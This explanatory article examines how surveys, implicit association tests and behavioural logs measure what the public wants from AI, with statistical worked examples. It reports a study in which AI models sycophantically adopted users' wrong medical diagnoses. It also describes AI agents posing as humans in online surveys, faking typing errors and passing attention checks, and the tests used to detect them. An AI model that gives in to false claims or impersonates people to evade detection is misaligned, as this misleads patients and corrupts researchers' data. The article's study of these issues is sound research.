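# Surveys, implicit tests and behaviour as evidence of what the public wants from AI

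## What counts as evidence of what the public wants from AI?

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) defines AI alignment as the process of training AI models to behave according to human preferences and values. In practice, alignment determines how a chatbot answers, which requests it refuses and what it recommends. The results affect millions of people, few of whom had any say in them, which is why developers and governments hold that AI should reflect public values. That requires finding out what those values are.

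Researchers study what the public wants from AI in three ways. They can use an explicit measure, which asks people directly through a survey question or rating scale. They can use an implicit measure, which infers people's evaluations from their speed or errors on a task. Or they can collect behavioural data, such as records of what people choose, use, rate or pay for. The results do not always agree, partly because the methods often measure different things. For example, they might give different answers about whether an AI assistant should contradict a user who is wrong about a medical matter.

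AI assistants often give in when a user insists on something false. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models 1,391 written medical cases and had a simulated patient insist on a diagnosis over three rounds, without reporting any new symptoms. When that diagnosis was wrong, the models adopted it as their own leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations on average, and in 32.1% when it was wrong but plausible. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the models behind the free versions of the two most widely used chat assistants, gave in to wrong but plausible diagnoses in 10.7% and 15.7% of cases respectively. The researchers call this tendency to agree too readily with the user sycophancy. How firmly a model should hold its position depends partly on what people want from it.

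### Attitudes, preferences and values

An attitude is an evaluation of something as good or bad. The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, a 20-item questionnaire, measures attitudes by how far people agree with statements such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister" (quoted in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*). A preference is a comparison, such as favouring one response over another. Developers use preferences in human feedback training, where they train a model on people's ratings of its responses or choices between them. A value is a standard that a person would defend and apply across situations.

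*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with an assistant that answers its user's email. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The user has always declined such requests, so the assistant politely declines this one. But the user would have granted it, because in a case this severe, care for the student outweighs the rule. The assistant misjudged what the user valued despite having a full record of their past choices.

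In the medical case, one person may, without contradiction, dislike chatbots, choose the gentler of two replies about a rash, and believe that anyone who gives medical advice should correct dangerous mistakes. A researcher would be wrong to report the dislike or the choice as the person's value. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The exact figures are uncertain because pairs of readers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but the pattern is large enough to hold despite this.

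Attitudes towards AI are even less like instructions for how it should behave. Two people who both dislike robots and find AI sinister could have identical questionnaire scores but want different chatbots. One might want a chatbot to stay out of medicine altogether, while the other, afraid of being misled, might want it to correct every error it sees. A developer with only their scores could not tell which chatbot to build.

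Attitudes to AI also depend on which aspect of it people are asked about. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, patients answered on a scale from 1 (oppose AI) to 5 (favour AI). They averaged 1.7 on dealing with AI in place of doctors and 3.4 on the usefulness and safety of AI. An overall average would describe neither opinion. Even the fairly favourable 3.4 doesn't show what the software should do when a patient has the facts wrong.

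### Private preferences and public values

So far these are things that individuals have, and "public values" is a narrower term. *What Do We Want From AI?* (Nelson, 2026) applies the policy scholar Barry Bozeman's definition to AI. In that definition, public values provide "normative consensus" (agreement about what ought to be the case) on the rights, benefits and prerogatives that citizens should and should not have; the obligations of citizens to society, the state and one another; and the principles on which governments and policies should rest. Unlike a person's private preference about what an assistant should do for them, a public value concerns what everybody is owed, including in conversations that person will never see.

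Antibiotics do nothing for a cold, but a patient who has always received them may want a chatbot to recommend them. Overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, and resistance directly causes more than a million deaths a year worldwide, according to figures cited in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026). The same patient may well support public health as a principle. A count of what patients ask for would leave out that support, as well as the interests of everyone else whom resistance harms.

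In *Public values*, Bozeman (2019) surveyed more than 2,000 US citizens. According to Nelson, over 90% supported values such as freedom of speech, equal access to civil rights and physical safety, and over 80% supported privacy and access to health care. But when Bozeman gave people short scenarios in which they had to act on such values, their answers were inconsistent. This seriously limits what we can infer from a list of shared values about how an AI should behave. Nearly everyone can endorse health and free speech and still disagree about whether an assistant should tell a frightened user that their theory is wrong.

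Human feedback usually doesn't separate personal taste from a view of the public good. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that a rater who picks one of two responses has no way to mark which of these the choice reflects. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds that some settings already have collective norms that individual preferences may not contain. Nurses may lean towards patient advocacy and physicians towards accurate diagnosis, but both professions work under shared principles such as autonomy and the duty to do no harm. Pooling the two groups' preferences may hide those differences.

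### One medical question, three kinds of record

A survey could ask people directly how strongly they agree or disagree with the statement "If a user is wrong about a medical matter, an AI assistant should tell them so". Their answers would be stated preferences, meaning what people say they want. Because the statement is about users in general, the answers might also reflect people's values.

Few existing survey items come that close. West Health-Gallup's *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information* reports how much 5,630 people trust what AI tools tell them about health. But trust is an attitude, and a person who distrusts the advice might want fewer corrections from the assistant or better ones. Open questions come closer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when a survey asked them to instruct an AI how to behave. Truthfulness came up in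 49% of the answers, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. But some people meant by truthfulness that the AI should cite sources, some that it should give expert opinion, and some that it should offer unpopular views. Those instructions could lead to quite different replies to a patient who has picked up a fringe theory.

Survey respondents choose between candour and comfort outside the situation they are asked about, when they are calm and have nothing to lose by choosing candour. Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, probably also makes them more likely to choose candour, since few people like to admit that they would enjoy hearing a falsehood.

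That worry is one reason to use a timed association task, which gives people less opportunity to compose an answer. The best-known one, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), compares how easily people group each of two categories with good words and with bad words. For the medical question, a researcher might time how quickly people pair "AI" with each kind of word. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups*, gave 99 Chinese speakers a version with a single target category and found that they linked AI more readily with high competence than with low, and with warmth more than with coldness. These results show how people evaluate AI as a category, not how they want it to behave. A person who associates AI with competence might want it to speak up, or to use that competence tactfully.

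A researcher could try to build the AI's conduct into the timed task. *Dual attitudes toward doctors* comes close to testing this, but with human doctors. Eight groups of participants considered medical situations that differed, among other things, in whether the doctor explained matters with empathy and whether the patient shared in the decision. Participants' timed associations with doctors were generally positive, and neither difference in the doctor's behaviour had a significant effect on them. Perhaps such behaviour doesn't affect quick associations, or perhaps the task was too coarse to detect a change. Either way, the scores would have been a poor guide to how patients wanted the doctor to act.

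A log of ratings records how users reacted to particular responses, such as a thumbs-down for a correction or a thumbs-up for reassurance. A developer might use these ratings to infer users' revealed preferences, meaning what their choices imply they want, given assumptions about how they choose. But the log would not include users' reasons, which matter a great deal here.

Raghunath and colleagues showed 100 adults on a campus in Bangalore pairs of chatbot transcripts about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Both chatbots diagnosed the problem correctly, but one recommended treatment that followed clinical guidelines and the other recommended what local doctors often prescribe against the guidelines, such as antibiotics for the cold. When asked whose advice they would accept, 54 people chose the over-prescribing chatbot in at least two of the three cases, a split that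 chance could easily produce. Preferences differed more by education, with 64% of those with a degree favouring the correct advice, compared with 28% of those without one. People who rejected the correct advice said that telling a patient to rest is not treatment, or that their own doctor always gives antibiotics.

The researchers then showed another 100 people the over-prescribing chatbot beside one that gave the correct advice with a short explanation, for instance that antibiotics don't treat colds because they only work on bacterial infections. This time, 85% preferred the correct advice. A developer who had only the earlier group's votes might have concluded that about half the public wants the wrong medicine, when many seem to have wanted a reason. The samples were small and drawn from one institution, and no participant was choosing treatment for their own illness, so the percentages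 will not carry over to other places. Still, the shift was large enough that it is hard to treat a vote as evidence of a stable preference.

A log also lacks any independent check on whether the advice was right. *What's the Difference?* (2026) notes that lay users have little basis of their own for judging a medical recommendation. Their approval therefore says little about accuracy, and it can even fall as accuracy rises. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found that people rated an assistant instructed to put accuracy before agreement as less respectful and less satisfying than the same model without those instructions, although it stuck to the truth far better under pressure on a separate test. Their participants discussed policy and wrote emails, so it is unclear whether patients would react the same way.

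### How to judge a measure

Reliability is the consistency of a score. If a questionnaire has several items on one topic, people who score high on one should tend to score high on the others, and researchers summarise this with Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1. Hegemann and colleagues built a 13-item scale of how far users feel that an AI system shares their values, and its two parts had alphas of 0.91 and 0.89, which is high. Reliability can also mean that the same person gets a similar score a month later, or that two people who code the same material agree. The PRISM answers, the source of the 49% for truthfulness, are less reliable in this last sense. Two human coders reached an average kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

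A reliable score may still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects what it is meant to measure, and there is no single test for it. Hegemann and colleagues checked their scale of perceived alignment by comparing people who watched a self-driving car make a risky turn with people who watched a careful one. The first group should score the car lower, and they did on the part of the scale about outcomes, by about 0.8 standard deviations. Such checks are needed because a scale's name doesn't establish what it measures. Olpak (2026), in *Contemporary AI attitude scale research*, reviewed 51 studies of AI attitude scales and found that instruments with the same label often had different contents. For example, one covers positive and negative attitudes, while another covers "operational and workforce impact" and "clinical benefits".

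Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts an outcome that matters. For example, agreement with the blunt survey item has predictive validity if it forecasts who keeps using an assistant after it has corrected them. Incremental validity is how much another measure improves an existing forecast. A timed task might forecast continued use but be of no practical use if a two-minute questionnaire already provided the same information.

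Researchers usually express such forecasts as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect one). Squaring r gives the share of the variance in one measure that the other accounts for. Variance is the average squared distance of people's scores from the mean. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variance (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09) and leaves 91% to other causes and to error. A correlation of this size is a weak guide to any one person but still gives some information about a large group. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 60% of the people in the upper half on one measure will also be in the upper half on the other, compared with 50% by chance.

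The same calculation is relevant to the dislike of robots. Hegemann and colleagues also measured affinity for technology, a person's general readiness to engage with it. It correlated at 0.17 and 0.11 with the two parts of their alignment scale, accounting for roughly 3% and 1% of the variance. Trust in the particular system correlated at 0.64 and 0.60, accounting for about 41% and 35%. How people felt about technology in general was a very poor guide to whether they thought a given system was acting on their values.

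Unreliable measures make correlations look smaller than they are. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, so with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, a true correlation of 0.45 shows up as about 0.30.

Calculating incremental validity also requires the correlation between the two predictors. In an invented example, a survey item correlates at 0.3 with continued use of the assistant, a timed task correlates at 0.2 with continued use, and the item and the task correlate at 0.3 with each other. Together they explain (0.3² + 0.2² − 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²) of the variance in continued use, or about 10.3%. The survey item explains 9% by itself, so adding the task contributes 1.3 percentage points, although the task would explain 4% by itself.

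## What do surveys tell us, and how far can the answers be trusted?

Most surveys about AI ask whether people like, trust or fear it, and fewer ask what it should do. One that does is *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025), which surveyed 1,756 people in the United States and 1,800 in Germany in March 2024. Respondents rated how important various criteria were to them "when choosing AI-enabled services", from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). Four of the criteria concerned output moderation, the ways developers adjust what a model produces: accuracy and reliability, measures against illegal or harmful content, efforts to reduce bias between groups, and the promotion of positive social values through "an aspirational view of society".

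| Criterion | US mean | German mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | 6.02 | 5.14 | 0.88 |
| Safety | 5.65 | 5.29 | 0.36 |
| Reducing bias | 5.54 | 4.75 | 0.79 |
| Aspirational values | 4.55 | 4.43 | 0.12 |

Americans put accuracy first and Germans put safety first, while people in both countries cared least about aspirational values, meaning an AI that promotes a better society. After Jungherr and Rauchfleisch adjusted for AI use, politics, gender and other differences, Americans still gave higher ratings on accuracy (by 0.82), bias (0.65) and safety (0.26), but not on aspirational values. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that Americans have firmer expectations because AI is a bigger part of their lives. Germans may also give high ratings less readily, but that should have lowered all four of their scores, and the two countries' scores for aspirational values are nearly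 equal.

All eight averages are above the midpoint of 4, which is unsurprising because respondents could give one criterion a 7 without rating another lower. The ratings therefore can't show what a model should do when two of these aims conflict, for example when an accurate answer is also dangerous. They also concern what people look for in a service for themselves, which may differ from what they think everyone is entitled to.

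People answer differently when they have to think of the criteria themselves. In the 1,500 open answers that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed, only 12% of respondents asked for equality or social justice, although Americans rated a similar aim 5.54 out of 7. The two results are compatible, because the open answers averaged 40 words and so show what came to mind first. People may support fairness when someone mentions it but not think of it unprompted.

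Open answers also show opposition that a list of attractive features would miss. About 15% of respondents mentioned how human-like an AI should be, and of those, 57% wanted it to be human-like and 33% didn't. Another 11% mentioned guardrails (limits on what a model will say), with 65% in favour and 23% against. 18% of all respondents objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence people's opinions.

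A wish for neutrality is hard to turn into a specification without showing people actual answers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study led by Serina Chang and Jonathan Stray, participants evaluate AI responses on political topics such as abortion or immigration and also give their own position on the topic, so the researchers can estimate approval separately for each side. Separate estimates matter because an average approval of 60% could mean that both sides find a response tolerable, or that one side strongly approves of it and the other thinks it unfair.

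### Do people's values divide them into camps?

If opinions about AI followed from people's wider values, developers could learn a lot from existing surveys on religion, politics and family life. Flanders and Nungsari (2026) tested this in *Conditional Values*, using provisional World Values Survey data on 40,960 people in 24 countries. They sorted respondents into 11 profiles using 243 pieces of information unrelated to AI, including religious belief, trust in institutions and views on personal freedom. They then checked whether the people in each profile thought AI was good or bad for humanity.

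Among those who gave an opinion, the share who thought AI was good ranged from 49.1% of "religious social traditionalists" to 62.2% of "secular private-choice individualists". But the profiles accounted for only 0.70% of the variance in the answers, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.08. Each profile contained many people on both sides, and three of the more religious profiles were almost as favourable as the most favourable secular one. The profiles depend partly on the method, since other reasonable settings moved many people into different groups. However, two versions rebuilt with equal numbers from each country still explained only about 1% of the variance, so the weak link between profile and opinion of AI doesn't seem to depend on how people are grouped.

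The best single predictor was whether people thought science and technology made the world better. This fits with an earlier survey of 3,524 US adults. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues found that scepticism about technology, aversion to risk, individualism and egalitarianism were important predictors of attitudes to AI. Specific values can predict an attitude even when whole worldviews do not. They also found that people who expected AI to bring benefits were more supportive of its use, but this expectation didn't predict how they thought it should be governed.

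The same person can hold both positive and negative attitudes towards AI, as Flanders and Nungsari note in their review of earlier research, so the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale scores the two separately. Someone might expect AI to cure diseases and also to destroy jobs. If asked to choose between "good" and "bad", that person has to leave out one of those views.

### Wording, agreement and looking good

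Survey answers depend partly on wording, because different words bring different considerations to mind. *DeliberationBench* (2026) includes a proposal that chatbots should draw on perspectives from the user's national organisations "regardless of their human rights records". Another version excludes perspectives that conflict with fundamental human rights. Someone who wants chatbots to use local sources might still reject the first version because of the reference to human rights. A headline about public support for local sources could therefore be misleading if it were based on either version.

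In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for wording effects in a dataset where 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100. They picked three pairs of requests that had the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety limits and 0 to a reworded version.

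Wording probably doesn't explain all of that 16.7%. Some people would have changed their rating even if they had seen the same words twice, and raters may see a difference between two technical requests that a researcher considers equivalent. In a smaller survey with minimal changes in wording, about 13% of people gave inconsistent ratings. The usual remedy is to give random halves of the sample different wordings and report both results. If support for a rule differs substantially between the halves, the public probably has no firm view on it yet.

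A related problem is that some people agree with almost any statement, because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), 1,800 people in the UK averaged 5.07 out of 7 on four statements about the risks of AI, such as "Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity." All four describe a danger, so someone who agrees by habit would appear worried about AI.

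A rough calculation shows how much habitual agreement could have raised the average. If 10% of the sample were habitual agreers who answered 6 to everything, the others would have averaged (5.07 − 0.1 × 6) / 0.9 = 4.97, only slightly below the overall 5.07. Habitual agreers would have to make up over half the sample for the others' average to fall to the midpoint. That is implausible, because the sample averaged only 3.84 on four agree–disagree statements about avoiding political conversations.

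Correlations are more vulnerable to some respondents' habit of agreeing with any statement. These people score high on both fear of AI and avoidance of politics, so the two could appear related merely because researchers measured both with agree-or-disagree statements. A simple solution is to word half of the statements in each set in the opposite direction, so that agreeing with everything produces a middling score.

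Reversed statements do little to reduce social desirability bias. Few people want to tell a researcher that fairness between groups is unimportant, however the question is worded. Answering online, without an interviewer, probably removes some of this pressure. Researchers can remove more of it with a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with, not which ones.

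Suppose researchers want to know how many people would rather have an AI comfort them than correct them. They give 1,000 people a list of four unrelated statements and ask only how many they agree with. Another 1,000 people get the same list plus a fifth statement expressing this preference, which some may be reluctant to admit. If the averages are 2.10 and 2.45, the difference implies that 35% agree with the fifth statement, though nobody was asked about it directly. The method works only if people count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change their answers to the others. It also doesn't protect people who agree with all five statements, because a count of five reveals that they agree with the sensitive one.

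This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If the counts in each group have a variance of about 1, the standard error of the estimate is √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or 4.5 percentage points, giving a 95% range of roughly 26% to 44%. Asking all 2,000 people directly would give a standard error of about 1.1 points, and a list experiment would need about 18 times as many people to match it. In this example, if 25% admitted the preference when asked directly, the list experiment could barely detect the 10-point bias and would usually miss a bias of 5 points. For most questions about AI behaviour, where the embarrassment is mild, a list experiment with an ordinary sample would probably be inconclusive.

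### Opinions made up on the spot

People also answer questions on which they have no opinion. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers on several issues were only weakly correlated over time, which suggested that many had no stable view. People may answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Results can change a lot when "don't know" is an option.

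In the World Values Survey, whether a majority considered AI good for humanity depends on how people without an opinion are counted. Of those who called AI either good or bad for humanity, 57% chose good. But 4,730 respondents had not heard of AI and another 1,963 said they didn't know, so those who chose good made up only 47% of the whole sample.

The clearest sign that someone has no opinion is that they answer the same question differently when asked again. In a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 57% of these cases reflected no real preference and 32% reflected a preference constructed on the spot, as might happen if someone found a neutral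 reply about a celebrity balanced at one moment and evasive at the next. These percentages apply only to the 44 inconsistent cases, not to all the ratings in the dataset.

When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped inconsistent raters from the harm dataset, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. The less consistent half of the raters had scored requests about 13 points lower for harm. The researchers take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. The gap could also arise because people who rate almost everything near 100 have much less room to be inconsistent than people who see degrees of harm. Dropping inconsistent raters may therefore remove people with a real and more permissive view, so developers should be wary of screening raters for consistency.

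### The same moral question, asked again

People should answer moral questions more consistently, because they tend to think of their morals as settled. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of dependents. The researchers repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing the order of the patients and features to make repeats harder to notice.

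When one patient had a clearly stronger case, people who faced the same choice repeatedly picked the same patient at least 99% of the time. On three pairs of patients that divided the 52 people in the main analysis, they departed from their own usual choice 12–14% of the time. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause, since people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. People also changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients almost equally.

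A 13% rate of departure is worse than it sounds for a survey that asks only once, because someone who picks patient A 87% of the time will give conflicting answers about 23% of the time if asked twice (2 × 0.87 × 0.13). Across the whole public, such errors partly cancel out. If 70% of people favour A and everyone has a 13% chance of giving the opposite answer, the survey will show about 65% in favour of A (0.7 × 0.87 + 0.3 × 0.13). Random instability makes a majority look smaller but doesn't reverse it, whereas a loaded question can reverse it by pushing many people in the same direction.

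Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients, and more often on harder pairs. Instability also made people harder to model. One type of AI model, trained separately on each participant's choices, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The true rates of instability may be higher, because about two-thirds of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks didn't complete three sessions, and those who stayed were probably more conscientious than average.

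Repeating a question even a few times can show which answers are firm, but not why an answer changed. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore a change caused by tiredness and adopt one that came from reflection, but the choices look the same in both cases, so researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

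Repeating a survey also doesn't reveal errors that people make consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each could give the same ratings as before a month later, even though the two raters were answering different questions. Someone who always gives the respectable answer would also give the same answers on a retest.

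### Who is answering?

Most of these studies recruited people through online panels, whose members take surveys for money. Researchers often set quotas so that the sample matches the population on characteristics such as age and gender. But quotas can't make the sample typical in other ways, and panel members are likely to be unusually comfortable with technology. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues warn of this in their own sample, although they cite earlier research in which the same panel produced results generally similar to those from probability samples, where everyone in the population has a known chance of selection.

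The figures on AI use suggest the difference can be large. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's samples, 89% of Americans and 73% of Germans used AI-supported applications at least occasionally. They also cite representative surveys from later the same year in which 33% of American adults and 25% of Germans aged 16 and over had used chatbots or similar services. AI-supported applications include more than chatbots, which accounts for some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

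This may not affect the results much. Each extra point on the seven-point scale of AI use was associated with about 0.14 points more support for reducing bias and 0.21 points more for aspirational values. If the panels overstated AI use by two points, average support would be too high by only about 0.3 and 0.4 points, respectively. But the panels may still differ from the public in ways the quotas don't control for, and they exclude people who never go online.

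A more recent worry is that some respondents aren't people. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent built to take surveys while posing as a person with a given age, education and income. The agent remembers its earlier answers and makes plausible typing mistakes, and it passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response comes from a human.

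That experiment showed what an agent could do but did not measure how many were doing it. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing a single survey is much easier than joining a panel and keeping up a credible identity there for months. They also point out that Westwood withheld the agent's code, so others cannot check the result. They have an interest in the matter, since one of them works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it, but their distinction between completing one survey and staying on a panel is fair.

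Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested for AI agents among survey respondents. They first surveyed 211 people in person to find tests that humans rarely fail. Their best five tests, which included checks of typing patterns and hidden instructions that only an AI would read, flagged 2.4% of these people. Online, the same tests flagged 6% of respondents on Prolific, 20% on a Qualtrics panel and 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The Prolific figure was statistically indistinguishable from the in-person one.

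A study funded by Prolific flagged a much smaller share of responses. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The difference may come partly from the tests, since Zhang and colleagues counted anyone who failed at least one of five, and a person who pastes in text from elsewhere could fail. Westwood noted that outsiders can't check Prolific's detection tool. Still, both studies found Mechanical Turk far worse than the alternatives, so the choice of panel matters a great deal.

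Suspect responses are a particular problem for surveys about AI because they may favour AI. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests rated it 2.47 on average, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. As a result, Mechanical Turk respondents seemed significantly more tolerant of the practice than people surveyed in person, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed the flagged responses. If real support for AI is 50% and every fake response favours it, a survey with 6% fake responses would show 53% support, and one with 41% would show about 70%.

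The cost of running AI agents gives surveys some protection for now, but this will weaken as models get cheaper. One expert who knew all the tests built an agent that was never caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run when the survey paid $1. Real people can also corrupt the data. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes networks of people who trade Mechanical Turk accounts and fill in surveys for money, sometimes in a language they barely know.

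Jungherr and Rauchfleisch collected their ratings before the commercial agents that Zhang and colleagues tested came out, so the ratings are fairly safe from survey-taking agents. Open questions are more exposed to a milder problem, in which people ask a chatbot to write their answers. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample reported having done this. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, although some may have had innocent reasons. Chatbot use may undermine the value of open questions, which is that they don't suggest answers to people.

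### Making people choose

Even with these precautions, people can still rate everything as important. A conjoint design makes them choose between profiles that vary in several features at once. For an AI assistant, the features might be whether it corrects users, how warm it is, whether it cites sources and what it refuses to do. Researchers assign the features at random, so they can isolate the effect of each. If people choose 60% of the profiles in which the assistant corrects users and 40% of those in which it doesn't, correction raises the chance of being chosen by 20 percentage points, averaged over the other features.

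This format may also reduce social desirability bias. People who pick the flattering assistant could have picked it for its sources, so the choice is less embarrassing than saying outright that they like flattery.

The best evidence for the method comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities used to decide by secret ballot whether individual immigrants could become citizens. Voters received leaflets describing each applicant. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, showed survey respondents hypothetical applicants with the same kinds of features and compared the results with the real votes. Several survey designs matched the real votes well. The closest was a conjoint that showed two applicants side by side. Its estimates of each feature's effect were, on average, within 2 percentage points of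 the effect in the real votes.

The Swiss result is impressive for a hypothetical question, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Voters made a single decision from a written list of features, which is almost exactly what the survey asked people to do. People learn about an AI assistant by using it, and someone who chooses "corrects users" in a survey might then dislike being corrected. Studies comparing other hypothetical choices with behaviour have had mixed results, so we shouldn't apply the 2-point figure to AI.

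Conjoint answers can also be unstable, like those in the kidney studies, which used the same kind of paired choice. If people give the opposite of their real preference 13% of the time, every measured effect shrinks to 74% of its true size (1 − 2 × 0.13 = 0.74), so a real effect of 20 points would look like 15. Researchers can estimate this error and correct for it by repeating a few pairs.

Researchers also have to think of the right features to vary. For example, a conjoint survey on medical chatbots that varied the treatment but not the explanation would have missed what made the difference in the Bangalore study.

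## How does an implicit test work, and what does its score mean?

Unlike surveys, even conjoint ones, an implicit measure such as the Implicit Association Test (IAT) gives people very little time to think about how they want to answer. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) used the IAT to compare how 320 people in the Netherlands and Japan evaluated robots and humans. The test ran online and took about six minutes.

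Participants saw one picture or word at a time and sorted it by pressing "e" for the category on the left of the screen or "i" for the category on the right. The pictures showed human faces with neutral expressions and robots already on the market, half of them human-like. The sorting rules changed over seven blocks of trials, in an order like this one:

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
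| 1 | 20 | Robot | Human |
| 2 | 20 | Bad | Good |
| 3 | 20 | Robot or bad | Human or good |
| 4 | 40 | Robot or bad | Human or good |
| 5 | 20 | Human | Robot |
| 6 | 20 | Human or bad | Robot or good |
| 7 | 40 | Human or bad | Robot or good |

People learn the two rules separately in blocks 1 and 2, then use them together in block 3, where the left key is for both robots and bad words. Standard tests alternate strictly between pictures and words, so people must keep switching rules. Block 5 swaps the sides of robots and humans, and in blocks 6 and 7 robots share a key with good words.

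Someone who readily associates robots with bad things and humans with good ones should respond faster and make fewer mistakes in blocks 3 and 4 than in blocks 6 and 7. People also tend to do better on whichever pairing comes first, because the habit they form while practising it interferes with the second pairing. Researchers therefore usually give half the participants the opposite order.

### From response times to a score

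Suppose a participant averages 700 milliseconds when robots share a key with bad words and 800 milliseconds when robots share a key with good words. The D score divides this difference by the inclusive standard deviation, which is the standard deviation of all the person's response times across both pairings. If that is 250 milliseconds, D = (800 − 700) / 250 = 0.40. A positive score here favours humans, but the sign is arbitrary. *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) scored a similar test the other way round, so its average of −0.41 also favoured humans.

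Dividing by the standard deviation matters because people who respond slowly tend to have larger gaps between the two pairings. Someone who averages 1,400 and 1,600 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 500, also gets 0.40. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, checked this correction on a test comparing George W. Bush with Al Gore. Among strong supporters of either candidate, the raw gap was about six times as large for the slowest 5% as for the fastest 5%, with no reason to think slow responders had stronger preferences. With D, the ratio fell to 1.4.

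The same calculation means that D cannot exceed 2. If someone took exactly 700 milliseconds on every trial of one pairing and 800 on every trial of the other, each response would be 50 milliseconds from the overall average. The standard deviation would be 50, and D would be 100 divided by 50, or 2.

In the standard scoring procedure, researchers also discard responses that take over ten seconds and exclude anyone who responds in under 300 milliseconds on more than 10% of trials, because such people are usually just hitting keys. They replace the time for each wrong answer with the block's average for correct answers plus 600 milliseconds, unless the test makes people correct their mistakes, which already adds time. They then calculate one result from the practice blocks (3 and 6) and another from the test blocks (4 and 7), and average the two. If the practice blocks averaged 750 and 875 milliseconds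 and the test blocks 700 and 775, all with a standard deviation of 250, the two results would be 0.50 and 0.30, and D would again be 0.40.

Researchers used to discard the data from the practice blocks. But on the Bush–Gore test, Greenwald and colleagues found that scores from the practice blocks correlated slightly better with people's stated preferences (0.75) than scores from the test blocks did (0.70).

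Mistakes can affect the score a lot. Each one adds about 15 milliseconds to the average of a 40-trial block (600 / 40), so with a standard deviation of 250, five extra mistakes in block 7 would raise D by 0.15. The usual cut-offs are 0.15 for a slight preference, 0.35 for a moderate one and 0.65 for a strong one, so those five mistakes are enough to turn no preference into a slight one, and a score of 0.40 is moderate.

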